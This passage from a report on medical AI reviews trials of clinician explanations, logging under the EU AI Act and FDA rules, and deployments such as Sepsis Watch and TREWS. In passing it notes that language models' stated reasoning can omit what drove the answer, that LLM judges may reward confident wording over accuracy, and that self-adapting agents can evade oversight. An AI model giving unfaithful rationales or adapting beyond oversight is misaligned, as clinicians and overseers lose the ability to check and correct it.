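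Most medical research does not measure whether a system's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on writing second opinions for 190 difficult published cases. Another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, scored the reports for qualities such as factual grounding, coherence and safety. Making the systems follow a structured form of clinical reasoning raised the overall score for seven of the eight. None of the criteria covers whether the stated reasons produced the answer, so a system could score well with a good rationalisation. Bokov and colleagues warn about this, and cite a 2023 experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even when they contained errors.

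Citations let a doctor check a model's answer against its sources, but the doctor still has to open them. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that between 50% and 90% of responses to medical questions, depending on the model, weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported. A good citation helps a doctor find out whether an answer is true, though it doesn't reveal why the model gave that answer.

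### The Michigan trial of heat maps

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Of these, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist.

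Each clinician worked online through nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. The first two cases had no AI input and served as a baseline. The next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

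Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician looking at the heat maps could see that the highlighted areas were mostly outside the lungs.

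AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition:

| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73% | 73% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Heat maps reduced the loss by roughly two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but an effect of the measured size would offset only about a fifth of the loss. The loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often accepted diagnoses of conditions the patients didn't have.

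This result is striking because the heat maps correctly showed that the model was using the wrong part of the image, and the researchers had chosen maps they considered obvious. Yet clinicians didn't reliably act on what the maps showed. To do so, they had to know what the colours meant, see that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and then give the prediction no weight. Two-thirds of participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, so they had little reason to question the prediction.

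The trial was a web survey whose participants were younger than average. They were the clinicians who treat such patients, and they may understand image explanations less well than other specialists. Results might be worse on real wards, where Khera and colleagues, in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, expect time pressure to compound the errors. On the other hand, six cases give participants little chance to learn how a model behaves. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

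### Newer experiments with clinicians

Later studies mostly report that clinicians like explanations. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it. For diagnostic decisions, 23 of 34 reported a benefit.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions, and then to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. Only the last increase tests the explanation, and it was not statistically significant. About 60% of the reviewed studies had a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians. In the only real-time deployment among the stronger studies, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heat maps and didn't change their diagnoses.

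Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong model outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to slow clinicians down or show them contrasting explanations.

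Explanations in a specialist's own vocabulary may work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists assessed images of moles and melanomas with a system trained on dermatologists' annotations, which names the features it has detected and marks where they are. Average accuracy, giving equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations. But 20 of the dermatologists became less accurate with explanations. Everyone had also seen the same images with plain AI predictions first, so some of the gain could have come from a second look.

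*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial of written explanations. The trial randomised 101 US radiologists to no help or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

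Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians catch the model's errors, but their own figures make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning had better advice on average. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. However, that comparison excluded the cases where the format could matter most.

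When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6%. When given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they adopted its wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. Across the formats, whether the explanation was correct made little difference to the radiologists' behaviour.

Some trials can't show this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a trial, anything that makes people agree with the software will improve their accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content.

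### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the general case against relying on explanations in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argue that current methods can't reassure a clinician that a particular decision is right. An explanation is an approximation with its own errors, so the clinician now has two uncertain outputs to judge. Even a faithful explanation has to be interpreted. A heat map that covers the diseased part of a lung doesn't show whether the model used the features a radiologist would look for there, but a clinician may naturally assume that it did. They conclude that thorough testing of the model, including on patients from elsewhere, protects patients better.

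The argument depends on whether explanations look reliably different when the model is wrong. They did in the Michigan trial, but clinicians' accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points. Ordinary mistakes are probably harder to catch, because a network that misclassifies a cancer as a harmless nodule may well be using the right part of the image, and its heat map would then look correct.

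The title limits the criticism to "current" methods, though, and the critics were writing mainly about heat maps and feature attribution. The dermatology study used explanations closer to how specialists talk. Ud Din and colleagues also see better results for explanations that use clinical concepts or comparable cases, although they describe the evidence as methodologically fragile. Showing that the objection doesn't apply to these newer explanations would take trials with plenty of wrong AI outputs.

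### Other uses for an explanation

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help the people who build and audit models. An auditor can look at thousands of heat maps, notice that they repeatedly highlight a printed label, and retest the model with the label covered. A clinician looking at one patient's map can't detect that kind of pattern. Yoon and colleagues cite a US health insurance algorithm that was biased against Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the bias without seeing inside the algorithm, which shows that an audit can succeed without an explanation, but they needed large, detailed datasets and a good deal of ingenuity. Yoon's team argues that the job would have been much easier if they could have seen the algorithm's reasoning.

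Explanations also matter for patients. Yoon and colleagues point out that when doctors and patients decide together, they usually discuss why the doctor recommends a treatment more than how it works in the body. A doctor who can't say why the software flagged a patient has less to offer in that conversation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They compare opaque AI with diagnoses that doctors already give without an explanation, such as "idiopathic" disease, which has no known cause. On this view, patients can consent if they understand the likely benefits and harms. Doctors also risk passing on an explanation that sounds right but is false, and the patient's consent would then rest on it.

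A different reply is to tell clinicians how far to trust the output. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) recommends describing a system's intended use, limits, uncertainty and supporting evidence, so that clinicians can decide whether to accept an output, check it or reject it. This is sensible, but people don't always react to uncertainty as designers expect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested an extreme version, in which the software withholds doubtful predictions and tells the clinician that it "defers to you". They gave 259 clinicians cases like those in the earlier trial and measured how often they chose the right treatment for conditions the AI had got wrong:

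| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level but didn't reduce missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The experiment also made withholding more accurate than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. Showing a probability might work better than withholding the prediction, but this trial didn't test that.

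The most practical kind of explanation may be evidence that a clinician can check without knowing anything about the model, such as a guideline passage, a laboratory value or a visible feature of a mole. Blackman and Veerapen draw a related comparison with clinical guidelines and argue that a doctor can still exercise due diligence when a model lacks explainability. However, a model may cite only evidence that supports its answer, and checking that evidence takes time. In the radiology trial, GPT-4's step-by-step reasons averaged 189 words a case, three times the length of its plain output. At that length, a radiologist who read 50 scans a day would have more than 9,000 words to check.

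## Tracing how an output was produced and used

Developers offer explanations to help clinicians decide about a patient, and records help people find out later why a decision went wrong. Traceability depends on those records and doesn't require anyone to follow the model's calculation, so a hospital can have it even for a deep network that nobody can interpret.

### What a record needs to contain

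Before a medical AI is used on patients, its maker needs to keep the training data, or at least an exact description of them, and record their provenance: which hospitals supplied the data, who labelled them, and what anyone changed or removed. For example, other hospitals would have learned from a provenance note on Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data that the database stored normal heart rates as zero.

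*Record-keeping*, a technical guide to the European Union's AI Act, suggests giving every dataset a unique identifier, recording which data was used in each training experiment, and numbering each run that builds a model. An engineer can then trace the model a hospital is using back to the exact data used to build it.

The rest of the record builds up as the software runs. To reconstruct one decision, an investigator needs all of the following:

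| What to record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Training data and their origin | Did the model learn from patients like this one? |
| Model version and settings | Which software ran, and with what thresholds? |
| Patient data the model received | Were the data complete, and did they belong to this patient? |
| Output and its time | What did the model calculate, and was it before the decision? |
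| What the screen showed | How much of the output could the clinician see? |
| Who opened it, and when | Did the right person see it in time? |
| What they accepted, changed or refused | Did the output affect the patient's care? |

The log needs separate entries for the software's output and for what appeared on screen, because software often shows less than it calculates. In Gitau's bone marrow example, the screen does not show the haematologist the near-tie between two cell types, and investigators with only a log of the screen would not see it either.

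A language model needs a longer record. The model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The record should therefore include the settings that control the randomness and the full prompt, including any instructions from the maker or hospital that the user can't see. If the system looks up documents before answering, the record should include the versions it used, because a guideline may have changed since. It should also include both the model's draft and the text the doctor signed, to show where a mistake arose. If a draft discharge letter gives a dose of 5 mg and the signed letter gives 50 mg, the model didn't introduce the mistake.

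For an agent, the record has to cover each step. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide an agent's work into planning, action, reflection (checking its own results) and memory. For an agent that follows up patients at home, the log would include each question, the patient's reply, every search of the medical record and its results, and who approved any change to treatment. It would also need the contents of the agent's memory at the time, since a wrong fact stored in March can affect a recommendation in June. Dinc and Ardic warn that when an agent keeps adapting without oversight, its behavior is harder to reproduce and it is harder to hold anyone accountable for it. They want the agent's self-checks to be logged and tied to update rules that people set in advance.

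### A missed tumour after an update

Suppose a hospital uses software that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 1 for signs of a lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer. The software draws a box around anything that scores 0.50 or more. On 9 March, the maker replaces version 4 with version 5. On 12 March, a man with a cough has an X-ray. No box appears, and the radiologist reports clear lungs. In November, a CT scan finds a tumour, and radiologists reviewing the March X-ray see a faint nodule in the same place.

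Several faults would have looked the same to the radiologist, though the update is the most obvious explanation. The investigators start with the image the model received. If the hospital's systems had cropped off the top of the lung before sending the image, the nodule would not have been in it. In this case, the image matches the original.

Next, they run the image through both versions. Version 5 gives it 0.58, matching the March log, and version 4 gives it 0.59. The update hardly changed the result. Both scores are above 0.50, so a box should have appeared.

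According to the settings log, the hospital had chosen a threshold of 0.50, and the update reset it to the maker's default of 0.60. The model had detected the nodule, but because of the reset, the screen didn't mark it. The viewing log shows that the radiologist opened the image, with no box on it, at 10:42 and signed the report at 10:43.

| Record | Fault it can expose | What stays unknown without it |
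|---|---|---|
| The image the model received | Data fault: the image is cropped, corrupted or from another patient | Whether the model missed the nodule or never received it |
| Working copies of both versions | Model fault: version 5 scores the same image much lower | Whether the update changed the model's result |
| The score, the threshold and the screen | Display fault: the model detects the nodule but no box appears | Whether the model found nothing or the screen hid what it found |
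| Who opened the image and what they did | Human error: the radiologist sees a box and wrongly dismisses it | Whether anyone saw the result before signing |

If version 5 had scored the image much lower, the investigators would also have needed the training records to find out what had changed between versions. For example, the maker might have added thousands of X-rays with faint nodules labelled as normal.

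The radiologist missed a nodule that was visible, at least to people who knew where to look. Even a complete log can't show whether a box would have changed the report, or whether the lack of one made the radiologist look less carefully.

The record can also help other patients. The wrong threshold applied to every X-ray from 9 March onwards, so the hospital can search that period for scores between 0.50 and 0.60 and ask radiologists to read those images again. If it had logged only the boxes, it would have to recheck every X-ray without a box or run them all through the software again.

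### Keeping track of versions

The investigators could compare versions 4 and 5 only because someone had kept both. Version control means giving each release an identifier, storing an exact copy, logging what changed and being able to restore an earlier version. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing software that coordinates care, includes a registry that does this. The framework also requires regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that an update hasn't broken anything, and a period in shadow mode, in which the new version runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The hospital could have caught the reset threshold by running version 5 in shadow mode, but only if it had compared the boxes on the screen as well as the scores behind them.

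Regulators have a related problem, because they authorise a device on the evidence for one version. If every retraining needed a new application, makers would have a reason to leave an outdated model in use. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which a maker submits with its application to sell the device. According to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the FDA reviews the plan with the application, and the maker then doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan describes. The FDA announced its final guidance in December 2024 and issued a later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

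*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* sets out the three parts of a plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, gives a protocol for making them with pass marks fixed in advance, and assesses their benefits and risks. For each change, the protocol must cover how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*.

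*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how this worked for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. The developers kept the patients used for retraining out of the final test. They also had to compare the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse.

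These checks compare groups, so results for individual patients can still change. Suppose two versions each find 90 of the same 100 cancers but miss different patients. Their sensitivity is identical, but the new version misses 10 cancers the old one would have found. A hospital that doesn't log which version produced each output can't identify those patients. A plan also covers only the changes it describes, so it might not have prevented the missed tumour, which was caused by one hospital's settings rather than the model.

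Supporters hope these plans will also work for systems that keep learning. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats them as the key mechanism for regulating agents that change after deployment, since regulators designed approval for products that stay the same. But a maker can only include changes it foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which examines a plan to bring the same mechanism into EU device law, points out that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. This is a serious problem for self-evolving agents, whose main selling point is finding improvements nobody specified. In the UK, a national commission has recommended plans like the FDA's, but Mondaq notes that its recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

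Another gap concerns updates chosen with the help of a language model. Developers increasingly use one model as a "judge" to score another's answers, and may then choose an update because it scores higher. If the judge gives higher scores to confident wording, the chosen update may be more confident without being more accurate. In its guidance, the FDA asks for justified reference standards and for test data that the maker keeps separate, but sets no validation thresholds for such judges, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how makers should evaluate a machine supervisor, but doesn't specify what evidence a change needs when a judge selected it. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change, though it acknowledges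 that the feasibility of its proposals still needs testing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes most medical AI as high-risk. Its record-keeping duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The law that amended the Act in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

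Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of Article 12, which requires makers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" and record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the product after sale and its operation in use.

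The European Commission's *Article 12* is much less specific about what to record. Its detailed minimum list, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, covers only one category of biometric system. Nothing in the article expressly requires medical AI to log what the screen showed or whether the clinician accepted it. A maker could argue that a log without these entries is appropriate to the system's purpose, although it would have left the investigators of the missed tumour without an answer.

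Article 19 requires the maker to keep the automatic logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". It must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is "at least six months", unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives hospitals and other users the same duty, with the same minimum. Under Article 18, the maker must keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market.

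Six months is short for a disease that can take years to become apparent. In the invented case, doctors found the tumour eight months after the X-ray. A hospital that kept logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted this one in September. In November, the investigators could still have run the archived image through version 5 and got 0.58, but they might not have been able to tell what the threshold was in March or what the radiologist saw. There is a good argument that six months isn't "appropriate" for cancer software, but the Act leaves makers and hospitals to decide the right period.

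The words "under their control" create another risk, because a hospital may control very little of the log if the software runs on the maker's servers. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret logs. A hospital would be wise to secure access to the logs in its contract.

The July amendments could also narrow the maker's duties. A new paragraph lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law, such as the rules on medical devices, protects people at least as well. This includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty would remain. However, that duty covers only logs the system generates, so it depends on what the maker built.

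Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, but planned changes that the maker defined in the first assessment don't. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, and that the Act's concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU device law.

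### Testing an auditable system

Developers increasingly call their systems auditable but rarely test whether an audit would work. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated an agent that helps doctors plan treatment for complicated cases. The agent links each treatment option to the conditions that would make it suitable and the missing facts that could rule it out. In one archived run, for an oxygen-dependent 68-year-old whose cancer might have returned after surgery, the agent ranked cautious radiotherapy first, listed the tests that could change that choice, and gave a fallback. A reviewer can therefore check which assumptions a recommendation depends on.

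In the experiment, 250 physicians each wrote plans for nine cases, three unaided, three with a reference search tool and three with the agent. The plans were scored out of 100 on how fully they met requirements set by 20 senior doctors. Scores averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the agent. The search tool and the agent used the same knowledge base, so the five-point gap between them is the better measure of what the agent's structure added.

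This is a real improvement in written plans, but the cases were offline and the score measures neither patients' outcomes nor auditability. Plans that the agent wrote by itself scored 19 points higher than the average for physicians using it. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions, overlooked them or run out of time, and a score for the final plan doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To test auditability directly, researchers could plant known faults in a system, give investigators the logs, and count how often they identify the right cause.

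### The limits of a log

A log can record what a model did without explaining why. Rerunning version 5 reproduces the score of 0.58 but doesn't reveal what in the image produced it. Investigators can also read a language model's chain of thought if it was saved, but the Anthropic experiment with planted hints found that such reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. Investigators may not even be able to reproduce the output if the company that hosts the model has withdrawn it.

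Records of what the people involved did are weaker still. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors aren't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. Many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was supposed to do what, or because nobody exercised oversight, and a purely technical log can miss both.

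Adding a button marked "reviewed" doesn't solve this, because a click doesn't prove that anyone looked. In the experiment with withheld predictions, clinicians had ticked a box to confirm they understood what a withheld prediction meant, yet they may still have misread it. Recording how long an explanation stays open helps a little, since a doctor who accepts a long one after four seconds can't have read it all. A longer time doesn't prove that the doctor read it, because it may have stayed open for two minutes while the doctor was on the phone.

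Full records also cost money to store and search. To save space, a hospital can keep only a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. The hospital can use the hash to prove that the model received a different image from the one in the archive, but not to recover the image it received. The records are also sensitive, since a single prompt may contain a patient's whole history, and someone could steal or misuse any extra copy.

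The logs also hold information about staff. The log that showed the radiologist had not dismissed a box also shows that the report took about a minute. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system, but it sets no limits of its own on using the logs to judge staff performance. If managers rank doctors by speed or by how often they disagree with the software, some doctors will probably click "accept" to protect themselves, and the log will become a less reliable record of what they thought.

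## Designing systems with the clinicians who will use them

A hospital may learn from its logs that clinicians dismiss most of a system's alerts within seconds, but only after installing the system. Co-design is meant to prevent such problems by giving clinicians and patients a say in the design while it can still be changed.

### From a problem to a working system

Co-design starts with a problem that staff recognise, before anyone chooses a technology. Sepsis, for example, is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. A hospital needs better detection if its doctors notice sepsis too late, but something closer to a checklist if they notice it in time and then forget a follow-up blood test.

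Staff then agree on what should happen after each output. A nurse who sees a risk of 40% still needs to know whether to call a doctor, repeat a blood pressure reading or do nothing. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The sample was small, but the difference suggests that developers working alone may leave out guidance on how to act on an output.

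Once the action is clear, staff can choose the alert threshold, the score above which the software alerts someone. They also need to try out the display, because a screen designed for clinicians may still confuse them. *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays* (Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger, 2020) summarises an opaque model of sudden cardiac death as a decision tree, a format doctors know well. The tree had only eight end points and accounted for 88% of the variation in the model's predictions. But the results don't include a test with clinicians, so they don't show whether doctors would read the tree correctly or make better decisions with it.

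The tool next runs in shadow mode, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes as logging the tool's outputs but hiding them from decision-makers. This can expose faults missed by tests on old records. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that these tests can't establish whether the data a model needs are available at the point of care. A blood result in yesterday's record may not have existed when the doctor had to decide. Products already in wide use need local testing too. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* recounts that the Epic sepsis model had low sensitivity when outside researchers tested it.

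A silent run can't show how staff will react to alerts, so the hospital has to keep monitoring the system after it switches the alerts on. That requires a named person or team who handles complaints, tracks performance and can turn the system off. The clinicians in Mingels and Penders's study largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported limited support for dealing with errors.

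### How a threshold becomes a workload

Suppose an emergency department sees 210 patients in a shift, 10 of whom have sepsis. A nurse spends six minutes on each alert, reading the record and phoning a doctor. These invented figures show what three thresholds would mean:

| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | False alerts | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Nurse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
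| Low | 9 of 10 | 60 | 69 | 13% | 6.9 hours |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 32 | 40 | 20% | 4 hours |
| High | 6 of 10 | 9 | 15 | 40% | 1.5 hours |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one finds one more patient with sepsis and adds 29 alerts, or nearly three hours of work. That may be worthwhile if the department has a nurse to spare. If it doesn't, the nurse handling the alerts will start to skim them, and the low threshold could then catch fewer patients than the medium one. A data scientist can calculate the first five columns, but only people who know the department can judge whether its staff have time for the hours in the last one.

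The table counts one alert per patient. Software that recalculates a risk every hour can alert staff about the same person repeatedly, so they also need to decide when it should not send an alert.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

An earlier sepsis alert at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how Duke built a replacement called Sepsis Watch. The paper was written by members of the team that built the system, though it draws on interviews and observations by an independently funded anthropologist.

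Front-line physicians proposed the project in 2016. The team included nurses, doctors from several specialties, statisticians, data engineers and interface designers. The clinicians thought most failures in treating sepsis happened after someone had noticed it, because US treatment standards require dozens of steps within six hours, so most of the software tracks treatment. The team found that over 40% of sepsis cases emerged in the emergency department and chose to start there.

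A deep learning model scores every adult patient each hour. A nurse from the rapid response team, which handles deteriorating patients, checks the results on an iPad. Patients with a score above 60% appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse phones the emergency physician about each of them, and the physician decides whether to treat. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse follows the patient in the app until the recommended treatment is complete. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently, and the physicians don't see the app.

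Clinicians helped set the 60% threshold by reviewing patients' charts over several rounds. At that threshold, only 20% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis by the model's definition, so a physician who took "60%" as the chance of sepsis would have been badly misled. A nurse screened the alerts, which made this error rate easier to tolerate because the physician got a phone call from a colleague who knew the case instead of another pop-up.

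The team made no deliberate effort to explain the model's scores, for several reasons given by Sendak and colleagues. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and nobody fully understands how it develops, so it is unclear what a correct explanation would contain. The recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work.

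The team tried to earn trust and make itself accountable for the system instead of providing explanations. It compared the model with other methods on Duke's records and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. It wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, with a warning not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside board to monitor safety, and discussed turning the system off if patients' care didn't improve.

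The laboratory comparison has a weakness that Sendak and colleagues partly acknowledge. Doctors can trust a blood test they don't understand because regulators make sure such tests are reliable. But the rules for medical AI were still immature, so Duke had to do much of that checking itself.

The need for explanations also remained. Nurses began opening the patient's full record before phoning the physician so that they could answer questions, a step no one had designed. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even though model outputs don't, and at Duke the nurses connected the model's output to the decision. The team also found that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later, so trust alone did not guarantee that they were using it well.

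Sendak and colleagues wrote while the trial was still under way, and they don't report whether more patients survived. The Model Facts sheet records that Duke licensed the model to a company, Cohere Med, in July 2019. Duke's health system now has a wider programme that evaluates and monitors AI as part of its operations, according to Duke University (2026).

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In the Thai clinics where Google tested its deep learning system for screening, nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment, then sent the images to an ophthalmologist for review. The system could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

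Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with the Ministry of Public Health, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The nurses' skill at reading the images varied, so the software had a real problem to solve.

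Conditions in the clinics were harder than in a laboratory. Most had no room they could darken properly, and the software rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Rejecting doubtful images is a sensible precaution, but under the study's rules the patient then had to see a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. That could mean a day off work and a long journey, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

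The system also needed an internet connection to send each image for analysis. Slow connections slowed the queue, and one clinic that lost its connection for two hours screened about half its usual number of patients. Testing the model on stored photographs would not reveal these problems.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger study in Thailand's national screening programme. Of 7,651 eligible patients, 31.5% received a referral because of eye disease, low vision or an image the software couldn't grade. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. Specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the software worked alone.

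The larger study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede's paper came out the following month, so the study is not proof that Google fixed the problems its researchers had found. The two are better read together, as evidence that accurate software can still cause trouble in a clinic. Beede told NZ Optics, in *Adding a human perspective to AI*, that developers should evaluate a system in real clinics before wide deployment, as well as include diverse perspectives in its design. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the case among four examples of gaps in accountability.

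### Prompt responses to TREWS

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, monitored patients' electronic records for sepsis at five US hospitals. When it raised an alert, a clinician could open a page in the record and enter an evaluation. Its developers reported on 31,591 flagged hospital stays, about a quarter of which involved sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall.

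For comparison, the researchers said that users of most systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The difference is large, but those systems ran in other hospitals, which may have counted responses differently.

Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. For patients also flagged as high risk, the adjusted difference was 4.5 percentage points (Medical Xpress, 2022).

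These figures can't prove that prompt responses saved lives, because patients weren't randomly assigned to a prompt or late response. As Freethink explains, an alert may have gone unconfirmed for three hours because the team was small or overwhelmed. Patients on that ward might have been more likely to die with or without the software. The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could, but they couldn't adjust for any that weren't recorded.

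The study also compares two groups of patients who had alerts. Even if prompt confirmation does save lives, the study doesn't measure how many more people survive in a hospital with TREWS than in one without it. A trial could measure this by switching the system on in different hospitals on randomly chosen dates.

Several of the study's authors disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells a sepsis platform that the Cleveland Clinic began using more widely in 2025. *Clinical Domain* reports the clinic's figures that, across more than 760,000 patient encounters, the platform identified 46% more sepsis cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. That is impressive if it holds up, since lowering the alert threshold to catch more cases usually produces more false alerts too. But the figures come from the clinic itself, and they don't show whether more patients survived.

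### Weak evidence on co-design itself

None of the three deployments included a comparison between a co-designed tool and a similar one built by developers alone. Sepsis Watch differed from Duke's earlier alert in its model, staffing and display as well as in who designed it, so any improvement could have come from a better model or the extra nurse time.

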